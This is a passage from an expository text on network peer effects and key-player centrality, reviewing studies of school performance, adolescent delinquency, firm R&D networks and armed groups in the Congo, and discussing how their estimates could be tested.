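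Shangguan (2020), in *Peer effects identified through social networks*, applied such instruments in Uruguayan primary schools, comparing pupils within the same classroom. When the test scores of a pupil's peers rose by one standard deviation, the pupil's own reading and mathematics scores rose by about 40% of a standard deviation. The evidence for an effect on science scores was mixed. Estimates like this show that people respond to their peers, but the estimates do not rank people by influence.

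### School performance

*Peer Effects and Social Networks in Education* (Calvó-Armengol, Patacchini and Zenou, 2009) tested whether central pupils do better at school. It used Add Health, a survey from the mid-1990s that asked American teenagers to name up to five male and five female best friends. The main sample has 11,491 pupils in 181 separate networks.

In their model, one part of a pupil's performance depends on the characteristics of the pupil and the pupil's friends. The other part follows the response rule, with a standalone level proportional to the number of friends. In equilibrium, the second part is proportional to v_i − 1, which is Katz's index. The estimate of α was 0.57, with a standard error of 0.14. Pupils whose centrality was one standard deviation higher performed about 7% of a standard deviation better. The corresponding figure for parental education was 17%.

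This finding indicates that pupils with more exposure, meaning those who receive more influence, do better, but not that a shock to them would move other pupils more. The study could not separate exposure from this kind of reach because it counted a friendship as mutual if either pupil named the other, which makes each pupil's reach equal to their exposure.

In the survey, 14% of the friendships were one-sided. Calvó-Armengol and colleagues also tried a version with directed links, in which pupils respond to those who name them as friends. A later study of delinquency, using the same survey, assumes that pupils respond to those *they* name. Reversing the links swaps reach and exposure, so the two assumptions could rank different pupils highest.

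The size of the effect is also uncertain. Slides on the study by the same three economists give each friendship a weight of 1, but an α of 0.57 is too large for those weights. The smallest network in the sample had 16 pupils. If they formed a simple line, the spectral radius would be 1.97 and α would have to be below 0.51. The limit is lower for any other connected network of at least that size. The estimate presumably refers to a rescaled matrix. The slides also report centralities between 0.32 and 3.48 with a standard deviation of 2.79, but the standard deviation of numbers in that range cannot exceed 1.58. Since the 7% is the effect of one standard deviation, the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

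### Delinquency and the key player

Several of the same economists have looked for key players in crime. In *Criminal Networks*, Liu, Patacchini and colleagues (2012) contrasted punishing all criminals more harshly with targeting a few. They conceded that convincing tests of models of social influence were still "quite limited".

Lee, Liu and colleagues (*Who is the Key Player?*, 2020) applied the idea to 173 students at one American school in the Add Health survey. They chose the school because its friendship records were almost complete. They scored each student's delinquency from 0 to 6 by averaging how often the student did things such as smoking, getting drunk, lying to their parents or skipping school.

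With friends' friends as instruments, Lee and colleagues estimated α at −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They suspected that unrecorded traits affected both delinquency and the choice of friends, so they predicted each friendship from the students' grade, age, gender and race alone, and used the characteristics of these predicted friends as instruments. The predictions were poor, which made the instruments weak, and they added another statistical condition to make the estimate more precise. This gave an α of 0.086, with a standard error of 0.043. For a student with 5.6 friends, the average number named, a one-point rise in every friend's delinquency would raise the student's own by about half a point.

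They then used the fitted model to simulate the removal of each student in turn.

| Student removed | Predicted fall in total delinquency |
|---|---|
| Key player | 7.4% |
| Most delinquent student | 1.5% |
| Random student, on average | 1.3% |

The correlation between the key-player ranking and the ranking by delinquency was only 0.04. According to the model, then, expelling the most delinquent student would do little more good than expelling a student at random.

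A weakness of inter-centrality is that it assumes the remaining links stay the same after someone is removed. Lee and colleagues therefore estimated how students form friendships and, in their simulation, let the remaining students make new friends after each removal. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking that kept friendships fixed, so the simpler calculation was a good guide in this school.

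The ranking was much more sensitive to α. The ranking based on the first estimate, −0.03, had a correlation of only 0.38 with the preferred ranking. If the preferred estimates are right, removing the top student in that first ranking would reduce delinquency by 4.4%, compared with 7.4% for the top student in the preferred ranking. The preferred estimate of α is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.17. The study did not remove any students, so the 7.4% is an untested prediction.

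### Research by firms

In *R&D Networks*, König, Liu and Zenou (2019) studied firms that lower their production costs through joint research while competing for customers. Theorem 1 of Ballester and colleagues covers this mixture of helpful links and general competition. König and colleagues fitted their model to records of research collaborations and companies' annual reports, and worked out which subsidies would maximise total welfare.

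Golub cites this work as guidance on how governments can direct public money to firms whose research also benefits others. The guidance comes from the fitted model, not from a comparison of firms that did and did not receive a subsidy. The aim is also to raise welfare, rather than to find the firm with the widest reach, so a planner has to count both the research a subsidy can add and the sales the subsidised firm can take from its rivals.

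### Armed groups in the Congo

In the most detailed application, *Networks in Conflict*, König, Rohner and colleagues (2017) examined 80 armed groups that fought in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 1998 and 2010. They measured a group's action by the number of violent clashes it took part in each year, and used expert reports and battle records to identify its allies and enemies.

In their model, the groups compete for shares of a prize, such as territory or minerals. A group's share depends on its strength relative to the others. Its allies' fighting adds to its strength, and its enemies' fighting reduces it. A group can therefore fight less when its allies fight more, but has to fight harder when its enemies do. Allies' efforts are strategic substitutes and enemies' efforts are complements, so W has both negative and positive entries.

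König and colleagues used rainfall as an instrument for how much a group's enemies fight. Good rain makes farming more rewarding, so armed groups find it harder to recruit, and it also turns roads to mud. After controlling for rain in the group's own territory, rain in an enemy's territory should affect the group only by changing how much that enemy fights. The instrument would fail if a drought elsewhere pushed up food prices across the country or sent refugees into the group's territory. König and colleagues argue that neither was likely, because regions traded little with each other and very few migrants said they moved because of natural disasters.

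A group took part in an estimated 0.083 more clashes for each additional clash by its enemies and 0.114 fewer for each additional clash by its allies. (One page of the paper swaps these two estimates, but the ranges in its simulations match the assignment used here.) The instruments made a large difference to the estimate for allies, which was almost zero in an ordinary regression. The model also predicts no response to neutral groups, and the estimate for these was close to zero.

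The next step was to simulate the removal of each group except the national army and police.

| Group | Share of all fighting | Predicted fall if removed | With weaker responses | With stronger responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCD-Goma | 8.7% | 15.1% | 12.5% | 18.1% |
| RCD-Kisangani | 6.0% | 9.4% | 7.0% | 15.1% |
| Rwanda | 5.3% | 6.6% | 5.3% | 10.9% |
| Lord's Resistance Army | 4.1% | 5.6% | 3.8% | 11.5% |
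| FDLR | 6.6% | 5.5% | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Mayi-Mayi | 5.7% | 4.6% | 5.4% | 2.2% |

(The last two columns change both estimates by one standard error. The two RCD groups were rebel factions that Rwanda and Uganda supported, the FDLR was a Rwandan Hutu force, and the Mayi-Mayi were local militias.)

The FDLR fought more than the Lord's Resistance Army, but removing either has about the same predicted effect. The FDLR had six allies, who would have to fight harder without it, while the Lord's Resistance Army had only one. The two RCD factions rank first and second throughout, but the order below them is less certain. The Lord's Resistance Army ranks third if responses are stronger and about eighth if they are weaker.

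In the simulations, removing RCD-Goma reduced total fighting by 15%, while an arms embargo that raised the group's cost of fighting tenfold reduced it by only 3%, because other groups fought more.

Letting the remaining groups form new alliances and enmities changed which policy looked best.

| Groups removed | Predicted fall, links fixed | Predicted fall, links adjust |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 foreign groups | 27% | 41% |
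| Rwanda, Uganda and their associates | 46% | 33% |

New friendships hardly changed the ranking of individual students in the American school, but in the Congo, allowing for new links would reverse a planner's choice between these two sets of groups. As with the students, the predicted falls come from the model, and König and colleagues did not compare them with what happened when a group actually left the war. They describe the simulations as illustrative and advise caution about the exact numbers.

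### Does a fitted model show more than it assumes?

A sceptic could say that these key players are a product of the formula, because the Leontief matrix gives a top-ranked person for any list of links and value of α. Suppose the school's students did not influence one another, and the estimate of 0.086 reflected only shared surroundings. The calculation would still give the same key player and the same predicted 7.4%, but expelling that student would remove only that student's own delinquency.

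A high score is not by itself evidence of influence, but the data could have contradicted these models. The Congo study could have found that groups respond to neutral groups, or that they fight more when their allies do. Its results support the direct responses, the entries of αW. The model then assumes that these responses combine along longer walks as the Leontief matrix describes, and that they would stay the same after a group was removed.

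The studies also assume that people respond to the sum of their friends' actions, but people might instead respond to the average, as in Bramoullé and colleagues' model. With α = 0.5 and standalone levels of 1, three players in a line who respond to sums choose levels of 3, 4 and 3. The three call-centre agents form the same line but respond to averages, so they all choose 2, even though the middle agent has the widest reach. Central people can therefore be the most influential without being more active. Evidence that central pupils get better grades would support the sum model, but some pupils could still be influential even if central pupils did no better.

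Different motives can also produce the same responses. People may work harder because their friends' work makes their own more productive, or because they dislike being different. Both motives lead to the rule x = αWx + b, and in their survey *Peer Effects in Networks*, Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin conclude that researchers generally cannot use data on behaviour to distinguish such motives. This does little harm to a ranking by reach, because a given change in b has the same effect on actions in either case. But the motive matters to a planner who wants to raise total payoff, because conforming to friends and benefiting from their work differ in value.

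In schools, the model is about pupils' effort, but researchers usually observe grades instead, as Houndetoungan, Kouame and Vlassopoulos (2024) point out in *Identifying Peer Effects in Networks with Unobserved Effort and Isolated Students*. An easier exam raises a pupil's grade without any extra effort, so friends have no change in effort to respond to. A researcher who treated the higher grade as a shock to effort would wrongly predict that it spreads to friends.

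### Random shocks and laboratory games

Better evidence on α would answer part of the objection. Santavirta and Sarzosa (2025), in *Effects of Disruptive Peers in Endogenous Social Networks*, study disruptive pupils in Swedish classrooms where children choose their own friends. They rely on variation that they argue is exogenous to the classmates. Such work can show more convincingly that peers matter, but testing the ranking also requires comparing what happens after similar shocks to people with high and low scores.

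A researcher could, for example, offer tutoring to randomly chosen pupils and record how much everyone else's work changes. If reach predicts influence, the others' work should change more when the tutored pupil has greater reach. Studies of the deaths of eminent scientists come closer to this experiment than simulations do, because real people were removed from the network, but an average effect on collaborators does not show whether the deaths of more central scientists had larger effects.

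One school would not be enough for such a test. In the school that Lee and colleagues studied, the delinquency index had an average of 1.30 and a standard deviation of 1.01. If each student's score varied that much from year to year, independently of the others', the school's total would vary by about 6% by chance. That is almost as large as the predicted effect of removing the key player, and much larger than the differences in predicted effect between most students further down the ranking.

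A laboratory game avoids the three obstacles to estimating α. The experimenter chooses the network and the payoffs, so α is known. Positions are random, so linked players are no more alike than unlinked ones. The experimenter still has to test whether people's choices follow the equilibrium closely enough for the ranking to hold.

Bonacich's four-person hierarchy, in which B responds to A, and C and D both respond to B, would make a good test. At α = 0.8, a unit shock has a total effect of 3.08 if it hits A and 2.6 if it hits B. If only those directly linked to the recipient respond, the effects are 1.8 and 2.6, so B comes first. An experimenter could raise A's standalone level in some rounds and B's in others, and see which has the larger total effect. The test would not work in a network where the most central player also has the most direct followers, because that player would come first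 either way.

Participants' choices will probably not match the equilibrium exactly because small mistakes barely reduce their payoffs, as with Ruth's hours. The experimenter would need enough rounds for these mistakes to average out, or payments that penalize them more heavily. Even a perfect match in the laboratory would not show whether a list of best friends names the people a teenager actually responds to.
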